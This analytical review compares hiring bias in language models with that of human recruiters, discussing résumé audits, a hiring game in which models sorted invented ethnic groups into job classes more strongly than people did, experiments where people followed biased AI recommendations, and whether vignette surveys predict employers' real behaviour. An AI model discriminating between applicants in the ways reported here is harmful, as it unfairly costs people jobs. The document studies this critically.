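There is no strong reason to expect language models to show the same pattern as human employers. Customer prejudice and centralised recruiting may explain some of the differences between industries in human hiring, but a language model has no customers and no human resources department to check its decisions. If a model's gap differed between public and private jobs, the most likely reason would be something it had learned to associate with those employers.

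### Workforce shares, stereotypes or wording

A gap that reverses between male- and female-dominated occupations has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model may have learned who does each job, it may have absorbed beliefs about who is suited to it, or it may respond to particular words in the advertisement.

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
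| Actual workforce shares | The gap follows the share of women and reverses near an even split. The same job can have different gaps in different countries. |
| Stereotypes about jobs | The gap follows people's beliefs about the job, even where those beliefs are wrong. |
| Wording of the advertisement | Rewriting the advertisement changes the gap, although the job stays the same. |

Workforce shares and stereotypes explain the Bocconi results equally well, because most truck drivers are men and most nurses are women, as most people believe. Jobs where the stereotype differs from the actual workforce can help separate the two explanations. Legal assistants and clothing sellers in Lippens's study may be examples, since the model favoured women for these jobs although women were a minority in the international data. That supports the stereotype explanation, unless women hold most of these jobs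 in Flanders.

The best evidence on wording comes from the Indian postings. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that a selected list of words explained nearly half of the variation in Llama 3.1's probability of choosing the woman, even in postings they had not used to select the words. The model was more likely to choose the woman when a posting mentioned empathy, imagination, typing or flexible hours, and the man when it mentioned aggression, supervision, advanced coding, frequent travel or night shifts. These words only modestly matched previously documented employer stereotypes.

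However, the words were not randomised, so a word may predict the choice only because it reveals the occupation. Advertisements for construction jobs, for example, use the vocabulary of construction. The clearest sign that wording itself matters comes from the roughly 2 percent of postings in which the employer explicitly asked for a man or a woman. The models mostly chose the requested gender. Their agreement with the employer's preference ranged from 0.55 for Granite to 0.92 for Ministral, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But responding to an explicit request is different from reacting to a word like "supervision".

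Researchers could separate the explanations by also randomising the wording of the advertisement and whether the vignette says most current staff are men or women. If the gap followed the stated majority, the model would be using information about the workforce. If it followed the job title regardless, a fixed association would be more likely.

Models can also form such associations during the task. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes a hiring simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago in which the candidates belonged to invented ethnic groups. The models came to sort these groups into different kinds of job, and did worse than people in this respect. An invented group has no workforce share and no existing stereotype, so the models must have built the association from their experience in the simulation. The same thing could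 happen in a hiring system that keeps earlier decisions in the model's context, but an audit that sends each application in a separate request would miss it.

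## People and models given the same hiring task

Most of the human results described so far come from different studies than the model results, with different applicants, jobs and years. Some researchers have given people and models the same task, which removes most of those differences. In two of these studies, OpenAI's models showed smaller gaps between groups than people did. In a third, which used a game where the decision-maker learns from earlier hires, models sorted groups into separate jobs more strongly than people did.

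### OpenAI's models and human raters

A year after auditing GPT-3.5 with Flemish vacancies, Lippens gave people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same hiring task in *Humans vs GPTs* (2024). The models selected more candidates than people did and showed less ethnic bias. GPT-4 slightly favoured some ethnic minorities. Lippens suggests that models could help recruiters by making a fairly broad first selection, but warns that they may select the wrong people because they don't understand context, and that they could reproduce human bias on a large scale.

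*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used 736 real résumés submitted for 20 openings for project managers, accountants, salespeople and engineers. Eight students of computer science and psychology rated the résumés, and the researchers averaged the four ratings each résumé received. GPT-4 Turbo rated the same résumés. The students and the model both used a scale from 1 (far below the minimum requirements) to 5 (far above them), with separate ratings for experience, skills, education and certifications.

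The students seem to have been a reasonable substitute for recruiters. Three industry experts rated 60 of the résumés, and their ratings correlated with the students' at an average of 0.87 to 0.95, depending on the criterion. GPT-4's ratings were much further from the students'. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.79 among the students themselves.

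| Criterion | Correlation between GPT-4 and students | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Skills | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Certifications | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Vaishampayan and colleagues examined the cases where the students' and GPT-4's ratings differed by two points or more. In 415 cases, they had applied different scoring rules. For example, if a job required no certifications, the students gave an applicant who had none a 3 for meeting the requirement, whereas GPT-4 gave a 1. In another 109 cases, they differed on whether something on the résumé was relevant. For a project manager's job at a construction company, a student gave a construction safety certificate a 4, but GPT-4 classed it as unrelated and so gave it a 2. In 35 cases, GPT-4 had misread the résumé or the job description.

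The students had met to agree on how to apply the scale to each job, but GPT-4 had no such guidance. So the students and GPT-4 had the same résumés but slightly different instructions, which probably explains many of the 415 cases.

Differences between racial and gender groups were smaller in GPT-4's ratings than in the students'. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was fairer. The applicants were real people with different qualifications, so some difference in average ratings might be correct, and nobody knows how much. The low agreement also weakens the evidence, because a model that rated résumés at random would show no difference between groups.

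Cohen's d, the measure of group differences, divides the difference between two groups' average ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings. Random noise increases the standard deviation and so makes d smaller. For example, a 0.2-point difference gives a d of 0.25 when the standard deviation is 0.8, but 0.20 when it is 1.0. Averaging four students' ratings removes some of the noise, which makes the human differences look larger, though probably not by much because the students mostly agreed.

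### How the invitation rate affects the comparison

Lippens found that the models were less biased and less selective than people. These findings are hard to separate, because the size of the gap between groups can depend on how many applicants the decision-maker invites.

Suppose people invite 30 percent of group A and 24 percent of group B, and a model invites 90 percent of group A and 84 percent of group B. The callback gap is 6 percentage points for both, but on other common measures the gap would differ between people and the model.

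| Measure | People | Model | Who looks fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback gap | 6 points | 6 points | Neither |
| Group B's invitation rate divided by group A's | 0.80 | 0.93 | The model |
| Group B's rejection rate divided by group A's | 1.09 | 1.60 | People |
| Odds ratio | 1.36 | 1.71 | People |

The odds of an invitation are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. The odds ratio compares the odds for the two groups:

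$$\text{people: } \frac{0.30/0.70}{0.24/0.76}=1.36, \qquad \text{model: } \frac{0.90/0.10}{0.84/0.16}=1.71.$$

Six points is a fifth of 30 percent but a fifteenth of 90 percent, so the model looks less biased when judged by the ratio of invitation rates. But the model rejects so few people that the same six points make group B's rejection rate 60 percent higher than group A's. These measures are all valid, but they measure different things, so a claim that the model is "less biased" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies which one is meant.

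Comparing people and the model at the same invitation rate would be more informative. One way to estimate this is to assume that people and the model each score every applicant and invite everyone above a cutoff, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. People's invitation rates then imply that group B's average score is 0.18 standard deviations lower than group A's, and the model's rates imply a difference of 0.29. If the model used a stricter cutoff and invited 30 percent of group A, it would invite only about 21 percent of group B. Its gap would be 9 points, compared with 6 for people.

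That calculation depends on scores following a bell curve, and real scores may be distributed quite differently. For example, GPT-3.5 gave two thirds of the Flemish applicants a score of exactly 50 or 70. When a model produces scores, it is better to choose the cutoff that matches the human invitation rate and count the invitations directly, as Lippens did in the earlier audit with a cutoff of 75.

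The choice of measure can also change which of two published results looks fairer. GPT-3.5 in Gao and colleagues' audit and the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment had almost the same racial gap in percentage points, but GPT-3.5 invited far more applicants. GPT-3.5 therefore looks fairer than the employers by the ratio of invitation rates (about 0.98 versus 0.92) but less fair by the odds ratio (about 1.30 versus 1.12).

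The choice of measure matters less when the gaps point in opposite directions. If people penalise a group and GPT-4 favours it, every measure will show this, though the measures may still disagree about which gap is larger.

### A benchmark from a different task

Wang, Shen and Thaler compared the ratio of hiring rates for their models with the ratio for human employers. The human figures come from earlier correspondence experiments, and the model figures combine 20 post-trained models.

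| Difference between the candidates | Human employers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white | 32% fewer positive responses | Chosen 9% more often |
| Disabled instead of not disabled | 41% fewer | Chosen 6% less often |
| Woman instead of man | 4% more | Chosen 13% more often |

The models had to choose one of two candidates, so their average selection rate was exactly half. An employer in a correspondence experiment usually contacts far fewer than half of applicants, and can contact both members of a pair or neither.

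The racial result holds despite this difference in rates because its direction is reversed. The disability result probably holds too. If employers contact 15 percent of applicants without a disability, 41 percent fewer positive responses for disabled applicants gives an odds ratio of about 1.8, while a 6 percent difference around a 50 percent selection rate gives about 1.1.

The gender result is less certain, mainly because of the task format. In Rozado's audit, models favoured women mainly when they had to choose between two CVs. The models' 13 percent advantage for women comes from choices between two candidates, whereas the employers' 4 percent comes from decisions they could make separately, so forcing a choice may explain some of the difference. The prompt also stated the candidate's race, which most human experiments signal with a name.

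### A hiring game with invented groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a decision-maker can learn from the consequences of earlier decisions, which was not possible in the studies above. This is the Princeton and Chicago simulation with invented ethnic groups, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026.

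The player is a hiring consultant in a fictional city and tries to earn as many points as possible over 40 rounds. Each round has one vacancy and four new applicants, one from each of four groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player knows only each applicant's group. After choosing one, the player immediately learns whether the hire was a good fit, and earns a point if so.

The game has 20 jobs, grouped into four classes by how warm and how competent people expect workers in them to be. Doctors are high on both, lawyers are high on competence, childcare aides are high on warmth, and janitors are low on both. The player doesn't know that every applicant has the same 90 percent chance of success in every job.

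The human results come from an earlier psychology experiment with 200 online participants. They tended to repeat hiring choices that had worked early on. For example, a participant who had seen a member of the Tufa group succeed as a doctor kept hiring Tufas for similar jobs. Afterwards, participants rated some groups as more competent or caring than others, although the groups did not differ.

Wu and colleagues measure the sorting with a stratification index. For one game it is

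$$\text{SI} = 2-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4} H_g, \qquad H_g=-\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj}.$$

Here $p_{gj}$ is the share of group $g$'s hires that went to job class $j$, and $H_g$ is the entropy of those shares. The entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class, so the index runs from 0 (every group spread evenly) to 2 (every group confined to one class). The researchers average the index over many games.

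With 40 hires and four groups, each group gets ten on average. The table shows what the index would be if every group's ten hires were split in the same proportions.

| Hires in each of the four classes | Index |
|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Random assignment scored 0.25, because ten hires rarely split evenly by chance. People scored 0.84, equivalent to putting seven of a group's ten hires in one class. The leading models averaged 1.39, about 65 percent higher than people's score and equivalent to putting between eight and nine of the ten in one class.

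Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to people, scoring 0.89 when it wrote out its reasoning before each choice. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly, and OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering, scored 1.83. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

Within each family, newer and larger models scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, so Haiku must have scored below about 0.22, no higher than random assignment would produce. The newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly in the game but looked fairer on BBQ, a benchmark that tests for stereotypes with separate questions.

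Most of the sorting seems to have come from the early results of each game rather than from the groups' names. The same group ended up in different jobs in different games, about as often for models as for people. Wu and colleagues also asked five models for only a first hire, 20 times for each job, and calculated one index from the 400 answers. The results ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Random assignment scores 0.25, so the researchers take these results as evidence that the models had no initial associations.

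But the figure of 0.25 applies to 40 hires. Chance differences shrink with more hires, and 400 random hires would give an index of about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.23 when it answered directly, may therefore have associated some of the names with certain jobs from the start. Its sorting also varied less from game to game than any other model's. The possible association doesn't affect the main result much, because other models scored close to 0.03 on this check and still sorted the groups strongly in the full game.

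When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs stereotypically associated with each group, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52. This time each group mostly ended up in the same jobs from game to game, so the models were probably relying on existing stereotypes.

### What reduced the sorting

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the index by changing the model's settings, the information it had and its instructions.

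| Change | Effect on the index |
|---|---|
| Writing out the reasoning before each choice | Usually a small reduction, often not significant |
| Raising the temperature to 1.5 | No significant change in three of four models; Qwen fell to 0.91 |
| Stating each person's age and education | Average reduction of 0.70 |
| Stating each person's hair colour and tattoo shape | Average reduction of 0.42 |
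| Asking for fairness or describing fairness as a value | Some reduction, but not in every model |
| Paying a bonus for variety | Below random assignment for almost every model |

The two tests with personal details used a different version of the game, in which the model placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. With age and education added, most models came close to random assignment, but Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7. Irrelevant details reduced the sorting less, so the extra text alone does not explain the change. A résumé contains far more relevant information than age and education, so the sorting might be weaker in ordinary résumé screening.

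Without the extra details, the average index was 1.13 for placing refugees and 1.26 for assigning soldiers to training camps. Neither version awarded points, so the sorting did not depend on the model trying to earn points. The sorting also persisted when GPT-4o and Gemini acted as agents that used a software tool to make each hire.

The bonus for variety worked best. In addition to the point for a successful hire, the player earned

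$$\frac{1}{1+k},$$

where $k$ is the number of people from the same group whom the player had already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa in a class earned a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third. Over 40 rounds, filling each class from a single group would earn about 12 bonus points, and spreading the groups evenly would earn about 27. People given the same bonus sorted the groups more than almost all the models did. Gemini was the exception among the models.

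The bonus changed the models' objective, so their response shows that they can follow an incentive, but not that they had lost a tendency to generalise from a few cases. In a version where each group really was best suited to a different class of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

### Whether the sorting is a mistake

Because every group has the same odds of success, any strategy averages 36 successes in 40 rounds, whether the player hires only Tufas as doctors or chooses at random. A player who doesn't know the odds also has little reason to experiment. If Tufas seem to succeed about 90 percent of the time, no other group can do better by more than about ten percentage points. On this view, the models' choices were sensible, and the index measures something irrelevant to succeeding at the task.

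Wu and colleagues have two sets of results that bear on this objection. In the first, they lowered the chance of success to 10 percent for everyone, which gives the player a stronger reason to try other groups. The index fell. For Llama 4 Maverick, it was 0.31 with written reasoning and 1.23 without it. Only GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 with written reasoning scored below random assignment. These results are roughly what we would expect from players who repeat a choice after a success and switch after a failure. But the odds were still equal, so the sorting again did not reduce expected hires.

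They then made the odds unequal, giving each group a 90 percent chance of success in one class of job and 85, 80 and 75 percent in the others. A player who always chose the best group would average 36 successes, compared with 33 for one who chose at random, so settling on the wrong group now meant fewer successes on average. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference.

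Wu and colleagues conclude that early feedback influenced the models too easily, but the experiment was too short to show this convincingly. With 16 combinations of group and job class, 40 rounds allow an average of 2.5 hires for each. Reliably distinguishing a 90 percent chance from a 75 percent chance takes roughly 100 hires of each kind, so even a player who explored carefully would have done only somewhat better than guessing. The researchers also had no human results for this version, so they can't show that people would have learned more.

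The objection therefore defeats the claim that the models made worse hiring decisions than people, but the sorting is still harmful. A Reku applicant who wants to be a doctor loses the chance because a Tufa happened to succeed earlier. The employer gains nothing from this, since the odds were equal and spreading the jobs evenly would have been just as productive. The models engaged in a kind of statistical discrimination, based on false beliefs about the groups, drawn from a handful of cases.

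This matters most for hiring systems that keep a record of earlier hires and learn how they turned out. An employer may not know for months whether someone is good at the job, so a model that screens résumés would rarely get the immediate feedback it got in the game.

### People who receive biased recommendations

Employers often use people and models together, whereas a comparison between the two treats them as alternatives. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 21 percent of companies let software reject applicants without human review. A model's bias may matter little if reviewers correct it, but it will carry over into their decisions if they follow the model's recommendations.

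Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States through Prolific and had them complete 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. The jobs were either high-paid, such as nurse practitioner, or low-paid, such as housekeeper. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped hide the purpose of the study. The résumés signalled race through names and memberships in student and ethnic organisations.

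A participant who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose two men of one race and one of the other, so each set of choices revealed a preference. Participants made one set of choices without recommendations and others with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact fixed the recommendations in advance:

- Neutral recommendations included one white and one non-white candidate.
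- Moderately biased recommendations favoured one race at rates taken from real models. For high-paid jobs, for example, they favoured white candidates over Black candidates 83.5 percent of the time. In other tasks the researchers reversed the direction.
- Severely biased recommendations included only candidates of one race.

Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, their choices moved towards whichever race was favoured. When the bias was severe, they preferred the recommended race about 90 percent of the time. If every participant rejected the unqualified candidate, they would have invited about 95 percent of the favoured candidates and 55 percent of the others, a gap of 40 points.

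Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious". This seems to understate how readily they accepted it, since they mostly followed the severely biased recommendations too.

However, the candidates were about equally qualified, so following the recommendation was an easy way to break a tie. The experiment doesn't show that people would follow a biased model when it recommended someone clearly less qualified. The recommendations were also much more biased than most audits have found chatbots to be. Wilson and colleagues took the moderate rates from embedding models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study, not from chatbots. A gap of a point or two would lead to far fewer biased recommendations, though reviewers would also find it harder to notice.

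Neither participants' experience with hiring or AI nor their beliefs about race and status made a detectable difference. Those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant resisted them more in some conditions. Before the screening tasks, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily a person associates two ideas, in this case race and status. Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job by up to 13 percent.

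### From a smaller gap to "less biased than recruiters"

Suppose a study gives the same vignettes to a model and to recruiters, and the model has the smaller gap on whichever measure the researcher chose in advance. To conclude that the model is less biased than recruiters when they hire, the researcher needs three further premises:

1. The human answers reflect how recruiters treat real applicants.
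2. The vignette asks the model and the recruiters the same question.
3. The result from one model can be compared with the result from a population of recruiters.

The opposite conclusion depends on the same premises. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* cites the game with invented groups as evidence that AI can be more biased than humans towards applicants. But the human figure comes from the game's online players, and recruiters filling real vacancies have much more information about each applicant.

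If people show less bias in a survey than they do at work, the benchmark understates human bias. A model could then look at least as biased as people while being less biased than real recruiters. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no racial preference when they chose without recommendations, whereas employers in correspondence experiments have repeatedly favoured white names. The participants may have been less prejudiced than employers, or more careful because they knew researchers would see their answers. The benchmark can also overstate human bias if people rely on stereotypes more in a quick online task than when filling a real job.

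Researchers can avoid this problem by using results from real vacancies, as Wang, Shen and Thaler did, but then the model and the employers do different tasks. Giving both the same vignette makes the tasks more similar, but they may still interpret it differently. The students and GPT-4 read the same résumés and used the same scale, but they disagreed about what a 3 meant for an applicant without certifications. Models and people may also recognise a vignette as a test of discrimination, and may do so in different cases.

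The last premise concerns the human gap, which is an average across many recruiters. Some may favour one group and some the other, so an applicant rejected by one recruiter can still succeed with the next. Employers who use the same model expose applicants to the same preferences each time. Recruiters may also differ so much that a model's gap is smaller than their average but larger than many of their individual gaps, which is one reason to compare models with the spread of human decisions. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, by Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, makes this comparison possible with its "Labor Market Turing Test" of recruiters in Ecuador.

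## Whether recruiters' answers to vignettes predict whom they invite

The claim that a model is less biased than recruiters depends first on the premise that recruiters treat real applicants roughly as they say they would treat invented ones. Researchers often rely on this premise. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) cites a review of 441 vignette studies, 45 percent of which aimed to approximate what people actually do. Forster and Neugebauer tested the premise directly by sending applications to German employers and later asking the same employers to judge similar applicants in a survey.

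### The same employers in the field and in a survey

In 2022, Forster and Neugebauer emailed fictitious applications for apprenticeships in 24 occupations in electronics, laboratory work, administration and media. They sent one application to each of 3,002 companies and recorded whether the employer invited the applicant to an interview or an assessment test.

Forster and Neugebauer randomised the applicant's name (German or Turkish) and education. Every applicant had the Abitur, the German university entrance qualification, but some had also started a degree and dropped out. Ethnic discrimination is illegal and widely disapproved of, whereas employers can openly take education into account. The researchers therefore expected the survey to predict the effect of education better than the effect of the name.

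Eight weeks later, the researchers invited the same employers to an online survey, without mentioning the earlier application. Only 16 percent completed it, which left 480 respondents, nearly all of whom made hiring decisions alone or with colleagues. Each respondent judged eight applicants they knew were fictitious. The vignettes were more realistic than most, with a short cover letter, a CV, a photo and an abbreviated school certificate. Respondents first rated how likely they were to invite each applicant, then saw all eight together and chose whom to invite. Recruiters had described this procedure in interviews before the study.

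| Effect on the invitation rate | Real vacancies | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish name instead of German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points (n.s.) |
| Abitur and an unfinished degree instead of Abitur only | +2.8 points (n.s.) | −5.0 points |

The field and survey results differ significantly at the 1 percent level for each attribute. The survey was also precise enough to detect a gap of about three points between German and Turkish names, so a small sample doesn't explain why no gap appeared.

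The overall invitation rates were much closer, at 54 percent in the field and 59 percent in the survey. Comparing only these rates would overstate how well the survey predicted hiring. The match is also partly a coincidence, because the survey included some applicants with a lower school certificate, whom respondents invited less often.

### Socially desirable answers and low effort

Forster and Neugebauer had planned a test of the obvious explanation for the missing gap, that employers knew they should not mark down Turkish names and answered accordingly. They gave respondents six questions that measure a general tendency to present oneself favourably, such as whether they always stay factual in an argument. If employers were hiding a preference, the gap should have reappeared among the people least inclined to present themselves favourably. There was no significant gap among those people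 or among the other respondents.

Careless answers might also explain why the survey did not show the gap found in the field. Respondents spent an average of 31 seconds on each vignette, so Forster and Neugebauer compared fast, medium and slow respondents. They also grouped respondents by how seriously those respondents said they took surveys. None of these groups showed a gap like the one in the field.

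Still, these checks don't rule out social desirability. The six questions measure how people habitually present themselves, and someone who freely admits to losing their temper may still be careful not to reject Turkish applicants in front of researchers. The questions also measure this only roughly, with a reliability of 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

Social desirability explains the education result poorly, however, because no strong norm requires employers to say that they penalise university dropouts. Employers may instead have predicted their own behaviour badly, expecting an unfinished degree to bother them more than it does when a real application arrives.

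Forster and Neugebauer repeated the analysis with only the recruiters who decided alone, and again with only the 61 percent who found the applicants similar to those they usually see. Neither change brought the survey closer to the field results. They also tried using only the first vignette each respondent saw, in case people worked out the study's purpose later, and only the field results from employers who answered the survey.

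The last two checks are weak because each leaves only about 480 decisions. The margin of error is around nine points either way, too wide to distinguish a seven-point gap from no gap. This matters most for the question of who responded. Employers who discriminate less may be more willing to help with a study of hiring. If so, some of the difference between the field and the survey comes from the 84 percent who did not respond. The respondents resembled the full sample in company size and region, but that doesn't show whether they discriminated as much.

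### Pickett's objections and the reply

*Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice* (Pickett, 2025) argues that the two experiments were too different to compare. It lists five differences, and *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2025) responds to each.

The survey covered a wider range of applicants than the field experiment. All the field applicants had satisfactory grades, parents in skilled work and at least the Abitur. In the survey, grades and parents' occupations ranged from low to high, and a quarter of the applicants had only the lower school certificate. People who see a wide range of grades may give grades more weight and names less. Pickett found in the public data that only 310 of the 3,840 vignettes described the kind of applicant used in the field, and respondents saw 272 of those after judging other kinds.

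Forster and Neugebauer agree that this argument has some validity. But the applicants in their field experiment also competed with real people whose grades and schooling varied, and Forster and Neugebauer added weaker applicants to the survey to imitate that competition.

The field experiment had only four applicants, Leon and Julia Fischer and Mehmet and Zeynep Yilmaz, while the survey used a larger set of names. A name can also suggest social class or religion, and Pickett objects that nobody had checked whether the names were equivalent in these respects. Forster and Neugebauer reply that employers would have noticed the same names appearing twice, and that the CVs stated the parents' occupations, so employers had less reason to infer class from a name. When they controlled for first names in the survey, the estimated gap stayed at 0.1 points but became less precise.

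That control can't show whether applications under the name "Yilmaz" did unusually badly in the field. But an earlier German field experiment found a gap of similar size, so an unlucky choice of name is probably not the explanation.

Applicants in Germany usually include a photo, and the survey used different photos from the field experiment. Forster and Neugebauer admit that the photos affected invitations in the survey and that the choice of photos was "not ideal". However, the same photos appeared with German and Turkish names, so a photo could distort the gap in invitations between them only if employers reacted to it differently depending on the name.

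Unlike the survey, the real applications named schools and companies and explained that the applicant wanted to move back to their home town. Forster and Neugebauer needed this story because all the applicants had the same postal address in Siegen but applied throughout Germany. They left it out of the survey because it would have looked odd repeated eight times. The story probably didn't create the gap, because it made clear that the applicants with Turkish names had been born in Germany, which should have reassured employers if it had any effect.

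Respondents knew that the researchers could identify them. Eight weeks earlier, over half of the employers contacted had invited a fictitious applicant, who then declined or never replied. Pickett argues that this experience could have changed how they answered. Forster and Neugebauer respond that people always know when they are in a survey, and that he gives no reason to expect the earlier application to shift the answers in a particular direction. They add that, contrary to his account, respondents did not have to scroll to read a vignette and the applicants in the survey did not all wear the same shirt.

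The objections about the range of applicants and the setting remain valid after this exchange, so the study can't show why the survey and field results disagreed, or that every vignette study of hiring would fail in the same way. Forster and Neugebauer's statement that vignettes "are not suited for studying hiring behavior" is too strong for one study of German apprenticeships.

But these objections don't make vignettes a safer benchmark. Most vignette studies vary many attributes at once, show each person several applicants and leave out much of what a real application contains. If those features made the gap disappear in Germany, they could make it disappear in other vignette studies too.

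Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Too Soon to Dismiss?* and report that the original results fail some robustness checks. They also argue that the effects of education and ethnic origin differ between occupational fields, and that vignettes remain useful if researchers account for these differences.

That is a good reason not to rely on the average alone, but the samples are small once divided by type of job. Laboratory jobs had 398 real applications and 70 survey respondents, so the margin of error on the field gap is about ten points. The mix of jobs also can't explain the overall disagreement. The mix differed most in electronics, which made up 22 percent of the field applications and 13 percent of the survey. Even if the ethnic gap in electronics were 20 points larger than elsewhere, this difference would change the average by only about two points.

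### Earlier comparisons of answers and behaviour

Researchers often cite a study from Milwaukee as proof that employers don't do what they say. Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for 350 entry-level jobs, with one man in each pair presenting a drug conviction. The same employers later answered a telephone survey about a similar applicant. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* summarises the comparison, which Pager and Lincoln Quillian published in 2005. More than 60 percent of employers said they were likely to hire such a person, whether the survey described him as Black or white. When the men applied, 17 percent of the white applicants with a conviction and 5 percent of the Black ones got a callback.

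Pager and Quillian also found almost no relationship between what individual employers said and what they did. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, show that this finding rests on 11 callbacks from 156 employers. A study of that size would miss even a strong relationship a third to three quarters of the time, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. The data can't show whether employers who said they were more willing to hire were also more likely to call.

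This criticism doesn't apply to the racial gap, which was 12 points in the field and apparently absent from the survey. But the two tasks differed, because the survey asked about hiring one person, while employers in the field chose whether to call back a man competing with a similar applicant who had no conviction.

*Are Survey Experiments as Valid as Field Experiments in Management Research?* (Wulff and Villadsen, 2019) reports a field experiment on ethnic discrimination in recruitment, followed by two vignette experiments. There was discrimination in the field experiment, but respondents showed no preference between native and immigrant applicants in one vignette experiment and preferred immigrants in the other. These respondents came from an online panel, so Pickett's point about employers who had already dealt with a fictitious applicant does not apply, but they were not the people who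 had made the real decisions in the field experiment.

The best evidence on the other side comes from votes on citizenship. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether to naturalise individual immigrants, and sent voters a leaflet briefly describing each applicant. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with the answers of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, who judged invented applicants described by the same seven attributes.

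In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had a rejection rate 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Hainmueller and colleagues tried five survey formats. The most accurate showed two applicants side by side in a table, and its estimates were on average within about two percentage points of the real effects. People evidently don't always conceal discrimination in a survey, even on a politically sensitive subject. But the real decision was much like a vignette, since voters read a few facts about a stranger and answered yes or no. Voters also gave up almost nothing by saying yes, whereas a recruiter who invites someone gives up time and perhaps the chance to see another candidate.

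In a smaller experiment, reported in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* (2019), Petzold and Wolbring sent 140 students a misdirected email telling someone with a German or an Arabic name that they had won a scholarship. Another 140 students saw a picture of the email and said how they would react. Of these, 66.5 percent gave the highest possible rating for how likely they were to point out the mistake, but only 37.9 percent of the students who received the email did so. In both groups, students were more likely to help, or to say they would, when the scholarship was larger, and the name had no clear effect.

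Petzold and Wolbring conclude that vignettes can identify what influences behaviour even when they overestimate how often people act. The scholarship result supports this. The agreement about names is much weaker evidence because the field estimate had a margin of error of about 18 points.

### Norms and costs

Petzold and Wolbring suggest that survey answers match behaviour when there is no strong norm about the right answer, or when the norm is easy to follow in real life. Answers are misleading when a strong norm is hard to follow in practice, because a recruiter can tick "invite" in a survey without having to interview anyone.

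Möller and Petzold develop this idea in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* (2026), a review of 16 validation studies on subjects including hiring, deviant behaviour and digital privacy. They find that where norms are weak or the behaviour requires little sacrifice, vignettes often identify the right influences but overstate how often people act. In hiring discrimination, where the norm is strong and the sacrifice is large, vignettes tend to get both the influences and the frequency wrong.

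Möller and Petzold's explanation fits the Swiss votes and the German results for Turkish names. It fits the German education results less well, because there is little social pressure to hide a view about dropouts and the survey was still wrong. Before collecting their data, Forster and Neugebauer had registered a similar prediction that the survey would do better on education than on ethnicity, but it did not. Möller and Petzold also based their explanation on a review of existing studies, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

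### How the benchmark decides the verdict

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the German applications, and the model invites applicants with German and Turkish names at the same rate. It then matches what the employers said in the survey, but is seven points less biased than they were with real applicants. The table adds two other possible results, on the simplifying assumptions that every gap is exact and that the model and the employers invite similar shares of applicants.

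| Model's gap against Turkish names | Judged by the employers' survey answers | Judged by their real invitations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | About the same | Less biased |
| 3 points | More biased | Less biased |
| 7 points | More biased | About the same |

Whether a model with a three-point gap is better or worse than the same employers therefore depends on whether the researcher compares it with their survey answers or their treatment of real applications. The problem extends beyond ethnicity. A developer who trained a model to match the survey answers would teach it a five-point penalty for dropouts, although the employers showed no sign of one with real applications.

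Lippens found that OpenAI's models showed less ethnic bias than people doing the same task. If surveys generally understate ethnic discrimination, that alone would strengthen the case that the models are also less biased than real recruiters.

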